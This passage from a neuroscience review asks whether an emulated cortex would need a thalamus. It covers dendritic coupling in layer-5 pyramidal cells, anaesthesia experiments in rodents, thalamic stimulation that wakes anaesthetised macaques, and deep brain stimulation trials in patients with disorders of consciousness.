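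The same question is more tractable in an emulation, because an engineer can choose the neurons' excitability. A cortex-only emulation with its missing inputs set to zero would probably behave like the isolated hemispheres. But the engineer could, for instance, raise the neurons' resting voltage by the 5 to 15 millivolts that separate an isolated slab from a waking cortex. If the basal forebrain and its neighbours wake the cortex mainly by making its cells more excitable, a simple open-loop stand-in for them might be enough to end the slow waves. The lesion experiments make this plausible, because Fuller's rats had a nearly normal waking EEG with hardly any thalamus. The experiments don't show, though, whether the activity that returned was the kind that accompanies experience or only looked awake on an EEG.

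## How thalamic input couples the dendrites of layer-5 cells

An EEG sums the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so a waking pattern doesn't show whether those neurons are combining their signals normally. Experiments on single cells, mainly layer-5 pyramidal cells, address this more directly. Feedback to the apical dendrites of these cells can change their output, but in living mice it does so only while thalamic input and acetylcholine keep the path from the apical dendrites to the cell body open. Dendritic integration theory holds that consciousness depends on this path.

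### Two places where a spike can start

Neurons signal by firing spikes, brief reversals of voltage that begin near the cell body and travel along the axon. Layer-5 pyramidal cells can also start spikes high up the apical dendrite, near where it divides into its final branches. These spikes last longer, and calcium carries much of their current.

The two sites receive different kinds of input. Signals from the senses and from lower cortical areas arrive mostly on the dendrites around the cell body. Feedback from higher cortical areas arrives mostly in layer 1, at the far end of the cell, together with input from the higher-order thalamus. Within layer 1, thalamic fibres end in the upper half and cortical fibres in the lower half, according to Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*

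The feedback would hardly matter if dendrites were passive cables, because a signal fades as it travels. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, measured this fading in slices of rat cortex, with electrodes in the cell body and apical dendrite of the same neuron. In one cell, they injected 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) about three-quarters of a millimetre above the cell body. The voltage at the cell body rose by only 1.4 millivolts, far too little to fire a spike.

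Feedback has a much larger effect when it coincides with input near the cell body:

1. Sensory input raises the voltage at the cell body past its threshold, and the cell fires one spike.
2. The spike travels out along the axon and also back up the apical dendrite. On its own, the returning spike does not set off a calcium spike.
3. At about the same time, feedback excites the fine branches in layer 1. If enough synapses on one branch are active together, they produce a local event called an NMDA spike, after the type of glutamate receptor responsible. A single NMDA spike cannot reliably make the cell fire.
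4. NMDA spikes on several branches, helped by the returning spike, push the calcium channels near the main branch point past their own threshold. The result is a calcium spike.
5. Current from the calcium spike flows down to the cell body and drives it past threshold again. Instead of one spike, the cell fires a burst of two to four within about 20 milliseconds.

In the slices, a spike a few milliseconds earlier roughly halved the apical current needed for a calcium spike, to an average of 1.1 nA. All 27 cells responded this way, usually with two or three spikes. The apical current was typically smaller than the current needed at the cell body to make the cell fire. Larkum and colleagues suggest that fewer than ten synapses might supply this apical current.

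Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, repeated the measurements in layers 2/3, 5 and 6. A preceding spike cut the apical threshold of layer-5 cells from about 2.0 to 1.1 nA, a larger reduction than in the other layers. Cells in layers 2/3 and 6 also have dendritic spikes, but in slices these did not make the cell body fire bursts.

Published figures vary on how closely the inputs must coincide. Larkum and colleagues found the lowest threshold when the apical input began about 5 milliseconds after the spike, while a spike 10 to 130 milliseconds before the input raised the threshold slightly. Recent reviews give a wider window, such as the 30 milliseconds in *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* (2026). Part of the difference probably comes from counting both orders of arrival,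 since Ledergerber and Larkum found that in layer-5 cells the window extends to apical input that begins before the spike. The timing can also be less exact when the apical input is strong than when it barely suffices at the best interval.

The cortex can also block the burst by itself. When Larkum's group made a single neighbouring inhibitory neuron fire, the cell no longer produced the calcium spike or the burst, but its cell body still fired an ordinary spike. Stronger inhibition prevented calcium spikes for up to 400 milliseconds afterwards.

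### What keeps the path open

These slices contained no working thalamus, yet their layer-5 cells coupled reliably. The cortical cell therefore already has the mechanism for coupling, and the thalamus seems to supply a condition under which that mechanism works in a living brain. One likely reason for the difference between slices and living brains is that a slice is nearly silent, whereas a cell in a living cortex receives constant input that opens channels all over its membrane, so more current leaks out before it reaches the cell body. An emulation whose cells copied slice recordings might start out with coupled dendrites with or without a thalamus.

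Suzuki and Aru identify metabotropic glutamate receptors and muscarinic receptors, which respond to acetylcholine, as major contributors to coupling. Both are metabotropic, which means they start chemical reactions inside the cell that change the behaviour of ion channels. These effects last much longer than those of ionotropic receptors, which handle most fast signalling in the cortex and are channels that open for a few milliseconds when glutamate binds to them. Suzuki and Aru suggest that the metabotropic glutamate receptors work by releasing calcium from stores inside the cell, though they do not regard this as settled.

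The thalamus can activate the glutamate receptors on layer-5 cells. In their 2024 review, Whyte and colleagues explain that thalamic matrix cells reach both the apical branches in layer 1 and the oblique dendrites, which leave the main trunk lower down, in upper layer 5. Glutamate released at the oblique dendrites acts on the zone that links the upper dendrites to the cell body.

*Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability* (2025) proposes how this coupling might work inside the cell. Input from POm, the higher-order thalamic nucleus for touch in rodents, acts on pyramidal cells through one group of metabotropic glutamate receptors. It slowly raises the voltage of the dendrites, which brings other inputs closer to threshold. It also alters potassium channels that normally help to isolate the dendrite by letting current escape, so more current can reach the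 cell body.

### A worked example

A toy cell shows how a modest change in this path can have a large effect. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* (Yi et al., 2017) reduces the neuron to two compartments, one for the region around the cell body and one for the apical dendrite. A single conductance, *g*<sub>c</sub>, joins them and determines how easily current passes between them. The example below uses this layout, with calcium-spike thresholds rounded from Ledergerber and Larkum's layer-5 recordings. Its other values were chosen for convenience.

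Suppose that the cell body leaks current through a conductance *g*<sub>s</sub> of 20 nanosiemens (nS) and fires when its voltage is 15 millivolts above rest. If the dendrite stays at a voltage *V*<sub>d</sub> above rest for a while, the current entering the cell body must equal the current leaking out:

*g*<sub>c</sub>(*V*<sub>d</sub> − *V*<sub>s</sub>) = *g*<sub>s</sub>*V*<sub>s</sub>,  so  *V*<sub>s</sub> = *V*<sub>d</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub> / (*g*<sub>c</sub> + *g*<sub>s</sub>).

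Let *g*<sub>c</sub> be 10 nS in the coupled condition, so that a third of the dendrite's voltage reaches the cell body, and 2 nS in the decoupled condition, so that only one eleventh does. An apical input must reach 2.0 nA to start a calcium spike by itself, but only 1.1 nA just after the cell body has fired. A calcium spike raises the dendrite's voltage by 50 mV, while an apical input of 1.3 nA that fails to start one raises it by 12 mV.

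Feedback of 1.3 nA alone does not trigger a calcium spike. It raises the voltage at the cell body by 4 millivolts if the cell is coupled and by about 1 if it is not, so the cell does not fire either way. Sensory input alone produces one spike in both conditions. When sensory input and feedback arrive together, the spike that travels back into the dendrite lowers the calcium threshold to 1.1 nA. The feedback now exceeds the threshold, and the dendrite's voltage jumps by 50 millivolts. In the coupled cell, 16.7 millivolts reach the cell body and it fires again, while in the decoupled cell only 4.5 millivolts reach it and it does not.

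| Input | Spikes, coupled cell | Spikes, decoupled cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory input only | 1 | 1 |
| Weak feedback only (1.3 nA) | 0 | 0 |
| Sensory input and weak feedback | 3 | 1 |
| Strong feedback only (2.5 nA) | 2 | 0 |

Feedback doesn't change the decoupled cell's output, although the cell still responds normally to sensory input. In practice, the weak link would probably also hamper the spike as it travels up the dendrite, so the calcium spike might never happen.

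The change from coupled to decoupled is abrupt even though *g*<sub>c</sub> varies smoothly. The burst disappears once *g*<sub>c</sub> falls below about 8.6 nS, so a one-fifth cut, from 10 to 8 nS, would be enough. Other input to a real cell would make the change less abrupt, but the example shows why researchers describe a graded chemical influence as a switch.

The bottom row of the table may correspond to dreams and hallucinations, in which people have experiences with little or no matching sensory input. In *Apical amplification*, Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) assume that internal input to the apical dendrites is enough to make the cell fire in those cases, while in ordinary perception it only strengthens the cell's response to sensory input.

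### Layer-5 cells under anaesthesia

Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested the path in living mice in 2020. They used optogenetics to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, and a tiny prism on a thin probe to send light sideways into a single layer of cortex. This let them excite the tops of the apical dendrites, as a substitute for natural feedback, without directly exciting the cell bodies. They recorded at different depths to measure how far the excitation travelled.

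In awake mice, stimulating the upper dendrites with light quickly made the cell bodies fire. Under anaesthesia, the excitation died out on the way down and produced few spikes or none. This happened with isoflurane, with urethane and with a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, although these drugs act on different molecular targets. Suzuki and Aru argue that this explains why anaesthesia disrupts feedback between cortical areas much more than it disrupts sensory signals travelling up into the cortex. Sensory signals arrive near the cell body, so they don't have to travel down from the upper dendrites.

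To find the cause, Suzuki and Larkum blocked metabotropic glutamate receptors, which decoupled the dendrites just as anaesthesia did. Blocking acetylcholine receptors had the same effect, as did inactivating the higher-order thalamus with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. This is the most direct evidence that the cortex needs the thalamus for something specific, because it links a thalamic nucleus to a measurable change inside cortical cells.

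Anaesthetics also quieten POm, the relevant part of the thalamus. *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting* (2019) reports that POm neurons in sedated rats fired 13.2 spikes a second on average, but only 1 a second once the rats received isoflurane. The drug might therefore decouple the dendrites of layer-5 cells by quietening the thalamus. But layer-5 cells also provide POm's main drive, and inactivating the touch cortex strongly reduces POm firing, so the drug could have disrupted either the thalamus or the cortex first.

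A flash of light excites many dendrites at once, which natural feedback may never do. Aru and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Murayama and Larkum that used a natural stimulus, a puff of air on the hindlimb. Calcium activity in the apical dendrites was four times as strong in quietly awake rats as in anaesthetised ones. When a rat moved its leg in response, the activity was 14 times as strong and lasted several seconds. Aru and colleagues suggest that the rats felt the puffs that made them move and missed the others. Movement might also have raised the activity directly.

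Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) compared the spontaneous activity of cortical cell types, without manipulating the dendrites, in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*. Several anaesthetics made layer-5 pyramidal cells in mice fire in synchrony over large distances. No other cortical cell type did so consistently, not even the cortical neurons that send input to the layer-5 cells. The synchrony had no regular rhythm, so it was not simply a slow wave. It appeared as the mice lost consciousness and faded as they recovered. Cells that fire in synchrony carry redundant information, so synchrony in the main output cells would reduce how much information the cortex can send elsewhere.

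A different method applied to the same recordings also supports decoupling. Under anaesthesia, activity was synchronous within the apical dendrites and within the dendrites near the cell body, but only the latter stayed synchronised with the cell body's firing. The sample was modest, with nine awake mice and eight for each anaesthetic, according to Kordas (2026) in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*.

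A similar decoupling may occur in natural sleep. During sleep spindles, the apical dendrites of layer-5 cells follow the spindle rhythm while their cell bodies do not, and Suzuki and Aru take this as evidence that sleep and anaesthesia share a cellular mechanism. Cells in layers 2 and 3 do not show this split. Spindles occupy only a small part of the night, so it is unclear whether layer-5 cells remain decoupled throughout dreamless sleep.

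### Whisker touches that a mouse notices or misses

Anaesthesia changes so much of the brain that it is hard to isolate the role of one cell type. Perception experiments avoid this problem because the animal stays awake. Naoya Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues trained mice to lick for water when they felt a whisker move, and varied the size of the movement from undetectable to obvious, with some near the threshold.

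In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016) found that calcium activity in the apical dendrites of some layer-5 cells in the touch cortex tracked the mice's threshold for detecting whisker movements. For movements near the threshold, it also predicted whether the mouse would respond. Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a network model to reproduce these experiments. In *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, they reported that bursts at the cell body distinguished trials on which the mouse licked, even when nothing had touched its whisker, from trials on which it did not.

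The group then excited the apical dendrites with light. This lowered the threshold, so the mice detected weaker movements, but they also gave more false alarms. Inhibiting the dendrites with a drug raised the threshold, and so did inhibiting POm, as one would expect if POm helps feedback to reach the cell body. The result shows that POm makes touches easier to notice, but it does not show whether a mouse could notice any touch without it.

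Aru and colleagues favour the interpretation that the false alarms occurred because the mouse felt a touch that had not happened, which they call "bold but highly plausible". But a mouse might also lick more because it has become readier to act on weak evidence, without any change in what it feels. A rise in both correct responses and false alarms is the usual sign of this looser criterion. Licking alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same behaviour.

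Further experiments add to this difficulty. *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) reports that detection depended almost exclusively on apical activity in the layer-5 cells that project below the cortex, rather than in those that project to other cortical areas. The cells that project below the cortex feed the higher-order thalamus, as a supporter of the theory would emphasise, but their axons also go to the superior colliculus, which helps to orient the head and eyes, and to the striatum, which helps to select actions. They might therefore control whether a mouse licks and have less to do with whether it feels anything.

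The POm result somewhat favours the thalamic interpretation, because the drug acted on the thalamus and not on the other targets. An experiment would be more convincing if it interrupted the branches to POm while sparing those to the colliculus and striatum, or if the mouse reported a touch by withholding a movement.

### Dendritic integration theory

In *Dendritic integration theory*, Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) turned these findings into a theory of consciousness and named it. Aru and colleagues had already presented its main ideas in their 2019 paper. Layer-5 cells belong to two circuits, the loops that connect cortical areas and the loops that connect the cortex with the higher-order thalamus. Researchers had usually linked the cortical loops to the contents of consciousness and the thalamic loops to its state. If layer-5 cells serve both circuits, that would explain why the contents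 depend on the state.

The claim is roughly that when a layer-5 cell is coupled, sensory input and feedback can combine to produce a burst. Bursts strongly excite the higher-order thalamus, whose widespread fibres excite layer-5 cells in many other areas, so activity can spread and sustain itself. When the cells are decoupled, feedback has no effect on their output, bursts become rare and the thalamic loops lose their drive. Suzuki and Aru therefore call the receptors on the apical dendrites a switch for consciousness.

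Direct evidence shows that activity can spread along this route. In experiments that Aru and colleagues cite, stimulating layer-5 cells in the primary touch cortex activated the secondary touch cortex, and chemically inactivating the thalamic nucleus between them stopped this activation.

Unlike most theories of consciousness, this one predicts that cortical processing is unconscious if it leaves out layer-5 cells. This applies in particular to signals that pass quickly from one area to the next through the upper layers and never reach the higher-order thalamus. Aru and colleagues explain processing outside the cortex in the same way: people are unaware of the elaborate computations in the cerebellum and basal ganglia because layer-5 cells take no part in them. People can still become conscious of the results, because these structures send their output back to the cortex through the thalamus.

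The rule fits many facts, but most of them also fit other theories. For example, nearly every theory of consciousness has some explanation for why people do not experience what their cerebellum does. A better test would be to present a stimulus that activates only the upper layers of a cortical area and check whether the subject experienced it. If people reliably reported such stimuli while the area's layer-5 cells stayed quiet, the rule's prediction would be false. The whisker experiments test this prediction only in part, because apical activity in layer 5 varied with detection but the upper layers were never active alone.

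Another problem is that some animals behave almost normally without a cortex. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge this for cats and rats, and also that epilepsy patients remain conscious after losing large parts of their cortex. They set the debate aside because they think there are several levels of consciousness and at least some of them probably involve the cortex. That is reasonable for a research programme on cortical cells, but it weakens the claim that all processing without layer-5 cells is unconscious, unless animals without a cortex feel nothing.

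Marvan and colleagues, who include Bachmann, defend a related view with less emphasis on the thalamus. They point out that the apical dendrites receive input from higher perceptual areas, the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala (involved in emotion) and the brain's arousal systems, as well as from the thalamus. The cell sums these inputs in one place, and the sum determines only how strongly the cell amplifies its response, whatever the source of each input. If so, a thalamic input has the same effect on a layer-5 cell as any other input of the same size and timing. For an emulation, that would favour a stand-in over a full thalamus, provided that the stand-in supplied the right amount of input to each cell at the right moment.

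### How far the evidence reaches beyond rodents

Almost all the experiments on coupling used mice or rats, but the theory makes claims about people. Bachmann and colleagues accept that recent work in rodents inspired the theory, but reply that the theory also draws on decades of research in other species. Much of that research concerns the thalamus and cortex as large systems. It gives more support to the idea, shared by other theories, that the higher-order thalamus affects consciousness than to the particular mechanism in the dendrites.

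Human cells have active dendrites. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues found dendritic spikes in human layer 2/3 cells that differed from those in rodents. Larkum, who took part in the work, notes in a news story reposted by ECN, a neuroscience centre in Berlin, that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species. He adds that researchers do not know how they operate when the whole brain is active. The study also examined layer 2/3 cells, whereas the theory concerns layer-5 cells.

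The mechanism may vary even within one animal. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2020) tested a detailed computer model of a layer-5 cell that fires bursts when its two inputs coincide. The bursts disappeared when the modellers halved the length of the apical dendrite to match cells in a secondary visual area. This is awkward for a theory that makes coupling the general requirement for consciousness, since people are conscious of what they see. Marvan and colleagues put the minimum trunk length at about half a millimetre and reply that nearly all parts of the neocortex, especially in humans, have cells that meet it. But human cells are longer than rat cells, and a longer trunk also weakens signals more. Recordings from human layer-5 cells in working tissue would be needed to show whether thalamic input couples their dendrites too.

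### Cause or side effect

Anaesthetics decouple layer-5 cells and abolish consciousness, but they also have many other effects. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) reports that the anaesthetic sevoflurane inhibits layer-5 cells directly, through a type of potassium channel. Anaesthetics also affect inhibitory neurons, sensory relays in the thalamus and the arousal systems. Decoupling might therefore be a result of unconsciousness or a separate effect of the drug, rather than the cause of unconsciousness.

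Ketamine is the hardest case for the theory. Kordas describes a study in which people made unresponsive by ketamine later reported vivid experiences, while people equally unresponsive after propofol or xenon did not. If ketamine decouples human layer-5 cells as it seemed to decouple those of mice, then people can have rich experiences with decoupled cells, which would count against the theory. But the mice may have been in a deeper state than the volunteers, because Suzuki and Larkum gave ketamine with xylazine, itself a sedative. Kordas also notes that higher doses of ketamine produce slower and simpler cortical activity. Testing ketamine alone, at a dose comparable to the one that leaves people dreaming, would show whether the cells decouple in that state.

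Bharioke's group saw synchrony change just as consciousness was lost and regained, which offers some support for a causal role. But the timing would be the same if the change in synchrony were a side effect of whatever altered consciousness. A stronger test is to restore coupling under anaesthesia and see whether the animal wakes. Suzuki and Aru cite a partial version, in which activating acetylcholine receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex made animals recover sooner from anaesthesia. Those receptors do many things besides coupling dendrites, so the result is consistent with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

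Timing is a further difficulty for the account of perception. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (2017) notes that in recordings by Manita and colleagues, feedback reached the touch cortex too long after the sensory input for the two to coincide within the narrow window. A possible reply is that neurons rarely fire only once in response to a touch, so late feedback can still coincide with a later spike if sensory input keeps the cell body active. Calcium activity also lasted for seconds in Murayama and Larkum's moving rats, which leaves much more time for overlap than single pulses in a slice do.

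### Acetylcholine and the other inputs

Even if coupling is necessary for consciousness, the thalamus does not control it alone. Suzuki and Larkum found that blocking the acetylcholine receptors was enough to decouple the dendrites, and much of the cortex's acetylcholine comes from the basal forebrain, not the thalamus. Blocking the glutamate receptors was also enough, so both kinds of receptor seem to be normally necessary for coupling. An emulation with a thalamus but no equivalent of acetylcholine might have cells as decoupled as those in an emulation with neither.

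Suzuki and Aru treat this as support for the theory. They speculate that all the subcortical structures that influence consciousness may do so by acting on coupling, since the higher-order thalamus and the arousal nuclei of the brainstem both project widely to the cortex. That would explain why damage to any of several structures can impair consciousness. But it would also make the thalamus only one of several contributors, and its importance would depend on how well the others can compensate.

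If dendrites need the higher-order thalamus, Fuller's rats, which had almost no thalamus, should have had decoupled layer-5 cells, yet their waking EEG was largely normal. The rats may have been awake without experience, or their cortex may have compensated for the lesion. Acetylcholine and glutamate from elsewhere could have gradually replaced the thalamic input, since metabotropic receptors respond to glutamate from both thalamic and cortical axons. The muscimol experiment shows only what happens shortly after the thalamus is silenced, before the cortex has had time to adapt. Recording from the dendrites of animals weeks after a thalamic lesion would help to decide between these explanations.

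The cortex has at least one promising internal source of input to these dendrites. In their 2024 review, Whyte and colleagues describe cells at the bottom of layer 6 whose axons climb to layer 1 and set off calcium spikes in the apical dendrites of layer-5 cells. A cortex-only emulation would include these cells. But they are the only cortical cells that respond to orexin, a chemical the hypothalamus releases during waking, and without some substitute for it they might also fall short.

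### Core cells and the calcium-spike zone

According to dendritic integration theory, the diffuse fibres of matrix cells regulate coupling, but the anatomy suggests that core cells might also contribute. The apical trunk of a layer-5 cell passes through layer 4, where core axons are densest. Core axons from the sensory relay for touch also contact cells in the layers above and below layer 4. Whyte and colleagues describe the thalamic input to deep layers as sparse but possibly influential, and note that some thalamic cells have properties of both core and matrix cells. If core axons also form synapses near the zone where calcium spikes begin, a sensory relay could help start those spikes, and the higher-order thalamus would not be the only thalamic influence on the dendrite.

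A defender can reply that an axon may reach the zone without coupling the dendrites. Core cells act mainly through fast ionotropic receptors, while matrix cells also use the slow metabotropic receptors on which coupling depends. In the worked example, a core axon would add to the current in the dendrite, and a matrix axon would also raise *g*<sub>c</sub>. Suzuki and Larkum's results support this distinction, since blocking the slow receptors alone decoupled the cells, but the results do not show which axons released the glutamate.

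The answer affects how elaborate a substitute for the thalamus would need to be. If slow input from matrix cells only keeps *g*<sub>c</sub> high, it could be nearly constant, and a programmer could replace it with a fixed setting in each model cell. If core input helps trigger calcium spikes, it would have to arrive within the few tens of milliseconds in which they can begin, and it would differ from one patch of cortex to the next. POm's effect on the whisker threshold is consistent with either possibility, because a drug that silences the whole nucleus removes both any steady background input and any precisely timed signals.

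## Waking unconscious animals and patients by stimulating the thalamus

Researchers can stimulate the thalamus with an electrode that repeats the same pulse regardless of what the cortex is doing. If such a crude signal can wake an unconscious animal, an emulated cortex might need only a crude substitute for the thalamus. Three research groups have woken anaesthetised macaques this way while still giving them the anaesthetic. Surgeons have tried it for more than 40 years in people with disorders of consciousness. A minority have improved, mostly people who already showed some awareness.

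### Three experiments on anaesthetised macaques

All three groups aimed at the central thalamus, but with different equipment. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, placed a row of 16 microscopic contacts along the central lateral nucleus. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, used larger contacts and stronger currents, copying settings that had helped a patient. Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, used a standard clinical electrode and combined it with brain scanning. Each group stimulated only two monkeys.

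| | Redinbaugh and colleagues | Bastos and colleagues | Tasserie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic | Isoflurane or propofol | Propofol | Propofol |
| Main target | Central lateral nucleus | Intralaminar and mediodorsal nuclei | Centromedian nucleus |
| Strength | 0.2 milliamperes | 0.5 to 2.5 milliamperes | 3 or 5 volts |
| Frequency | 50 Hz; also 2, 10 and 200 Hz | 180 Hz | 130 Hz |
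| Comparison | Neighbouring nuclei, other frequencies | Lower current | Lower voltage, ventrolateral nucleus |
| Arousal score | 4.7 of 10, when it worked | Above 2 of 6, at the higher current | 9 of 11, at 5 volts |

The scores come from different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Redinbaugh's team gave up to two points for each of five signs: limb or face movements, mouth movements, body movements, eye movements, and changes in breathing or heart rate. The monkeys had scored 0 or 1 for at least two hours before the first pulse. When the current was turned on, they opened their eyes, blinked, reached out with their forelimbs and reacted more to a toe pinch, and these signs stopped when it was turned off.

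Most of the pulse trains had little effect, and only 55 of the 226 at 50 Hz reached a score of 3. The yield was low partly because the researchers moved the electrode up and down to find where stimulation worked. Arousal was highest when the row of contacts was centred on the central lateral nucleus. Sites that worked on one day also worked on other days and with the other anaesthetic. Stimulating those sites at 2, 10 or 200 Hz did not reliably raise the score. Redinbaugh and colleagues suggest that 50 Hz works because some cells in the nucleus fire 40 to 50 times a second in an awake monkey and more slowly during sleep or anaesthesia.

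They also recorded from 845 neurons in the nucleus and in one frontal and one parietal area of the cortex. Within the cortex, only deep-layer neurons fired less during sleep and anaesthesia, and successful stimulation raised their firing again in the parietal area. It also restored coherence, the degree to which two signals keep in step at a given frequency, between the deep layers of the frontal area and the top layers of the parietal area. Feedback travels in that direction, so the result fits the earlier finding in mice that anaesthesia blocks feedback more than sensory input.

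The role of the deep layers is less certain than this suggests. Bastos and colleagues found that propofol reduced firing in every layer, and more in the top layers than the deep ones. They point out that the earlier study gave ketamine before propofol and compared waking and anaesthesia across separate sessions, whereas they followed each monkey as it lost and regained consciousness.

Bastos's team also measured how far stimulation returned the cortex to its waking state, on a scale where 0% is the anaesthetised state and 100% is the waking state. At the higher current, slow-wave power recovered by 44 to 89%, depending on the cortical area, and fast gamma activity by 47 to 77%. Firing rates recovered much less, rising from about 1 spike a second to 2.5, compared with 6 to 8 in the awake monkeys. In the frontal areas, anaesthesia had raised beta activity (roughly 8 to 25 Hz) above its waking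 level, and stimulation raised it further.

The low firing rates do not prove that the monkeys were only half awake. When the infusion stopped and they woke on their own, they opened their eyes while neurons were firing at 3 to 5 spikes a second, well below the normal rate. Stimulation raised firing to the level of natural waking in one temporal area, but not in the other areas.

### Testing for more than open eyes

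Because open eyes and movement are signs only of arousal, Tasserie and colleagues added a listening test that people and monkeys can take without responding. Each trial is a sequence of five short tones, and the test has two kinds of surprise:

1. A local surprise occurs within a sequence, when the last tone differs in pitch from the four before it. The brain can detect this by comparing neighbouring tones, a fraction of a second apart.
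2. A global surprise occurs across sequences. After the listener has heard the same sequence several times, a different one arrives. If the usual sequence ends in a changed tone, five identical tones are the surprise. Detecting this requires keeping track of a pattern over many seconds.

Earlier work found that the brain can respond to local surprises without consciousness, but that its response to global surprises is a marker of conscious access, meaning that the information is available for report and reasoning. Propofol disrupted this global response. With 5-volt stimulation, global surprises again activated a network of prefrontal, parietal and temporal areas, and no region's response differed significantly from its response in awake monkeys.

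This is the best evidence from the three studies that stimulation restored awareness as well as arousal, but it has several weaknesses. The awake data came from three other monkeys in an earlier study. The researchers also did not run the listening test while stimulating the ventrolateral nucleus, as they acknowledge and *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* also notes. The response might therefore reflect a general effect of thalamic stimulation on the cortex, although ventrolateral stimulation left the arousal score at 0. The monkeys also received a muscle relaxant to keep them still in the scanner, so nobody could see whether they were awake while they listened, and the team scored arousal in separate sessions.

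Tasserie's team also sorted the resting cortical activity in the scans into seven recurring patterns of coordination between areas. Awake monkeys spent similar amounts of time in each pattern, while anaesthetised monkeys spent most of their time in the one that most resembled the anatomical wiring. Stimulating the centromedian nucleus brought back a variety of patterns that the team could not distinguish statistically from waking, but stimulating the ventrolateral nucleus did not. Coordination between the thalamus and the cortex improved but did not reach its waking level.

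### Staring spells in awake monkeys

If 50 Hz wakes monkeys because it matches the natural firing of the central lateral nucleus, then other frequencies might disrupt a monkey that is already awake. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, tested this with the same type of electrode in the same nucleus. Two monkeys sat in a quiet, dark room and received one-minute periods of stimulation at 10, 50 or 200 Hz.

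Sometimes a monkey stopped moving and stared into space for about 18 seconds, with its eyes open and slow activity in its EEG. The researchers compare these spells to absence seizures. They counted 60 in 338 blocks of about seven minutes each:

| Stimulation | Blocks with a staring spell |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| 50 Hz | 14.8% |
| 10 Hz | 23.9% |
| 200 Hz | 30.0% |

Only the 200 Hz figure was significantly above the overall average of 17.8%, so the evidence that 10 Hz causes staring is weaker. The spells in blocks without stimulation may be lasting effects of earlier sessions, because spells became more common over days of stimulation and faded after it stopped.

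It is less clear that the monkeys lost consciousness. Two measures of neural complexity fell during the spells but not during ordinary long stares. One of them estimates how much information a network carries beyond what its parts carry separately. The recorded areas also grouped together in a similar way to how they do under anaesthesia. But the researchers counted a stare as a spell only if the EEG slowed, so differences in other electrical measures are not independent evidence. When the monkeys were earning juice by looking at a dot, spells occurred in only 2.7% of blocks. Having a task seems to help monkeys resist the effect, which suggests that the stimulation makes lapses more likely but doesn't directly switch off consciousness.

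In rats too, the effect of stimulation depends on its frequency. *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus* (2015) used light to activate cells in the central thalamus, and found that forebrain activity differed greatly between stimulation at 10 Hz and at 40 Hz. Stimulating other thalamic nuclei activated the cortex and striatum less widely. In related work, stimulation at 40 and 100 Hz woke sleeping rats, while 10 Hz made rats stop moving.

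No single frequency is right for every electrode, however. Stimulating at 200 Hz through tiny contacts at a low current did not wake monkeys, but stimulating at 130 and 180 Hz through larger contacts did. The experiments differed in target, current and electrode size, so they do not show which difference explains why 130 and 180 Hz worked. A safer conclusion is that the stimulation has to be strong enough, in the right place, and not too slow.

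### Patients with implanted electrodes

In 2007, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. They implanted electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides and switched them on and off over six months in a double-blind study. When the stimulator was on, he responded more often, controlled his limbs better and ate by mouth more. This is good evidence that stimulation helped him, but he had shown signs of awareness before the operation, so the study does not show that stimulation can restore lost awareness.

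Later studies included more patients but usually had weaker controls. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) review the past decade of these studies in *Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness*. Most of the studies use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which runs from 0 to 23 and scores hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal.

| Evidence | Patients stimulated | Comparison | Outcome |
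|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective trial at several centres | 2 vegetative, 1 minimally conscious | Before and after | Scores rose in all 3; none became fully conscious |
| Ten-year series from Zagreb | 27 vegetative, 5 minimally conscious | None | 4 vegetative and 3 minimally conscious patients improved |
| Hospital cohort, 2011–2021 | 37 | 328 patients without surgery | 32.4% against 4.3% improved within a year |
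| Pooled records from seven centres | 37 vegetative, 12 minimally conscious | None randomised | 7 of 49 recovered awareness |
| Pooled records from nine studies | 81 | None randomised | Average gain of 2.15 points; 39.5% gained 3 or more |

The two pooled analyses, published in 2025 and 2026, include some of the same patients, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The hospital cohort has by far the largest effect, but the doctors chose who had the operation, and they probably chose patients with better prospects. In an earlier Zagreb series, the team used scans and tests of the brain's electrical responses to select only 14 of 49 patients for implants. The odds ratio after statistical adjustment was 11.9 in favour of surgery, but adjustment can correct only for differences that the doctors recorded.

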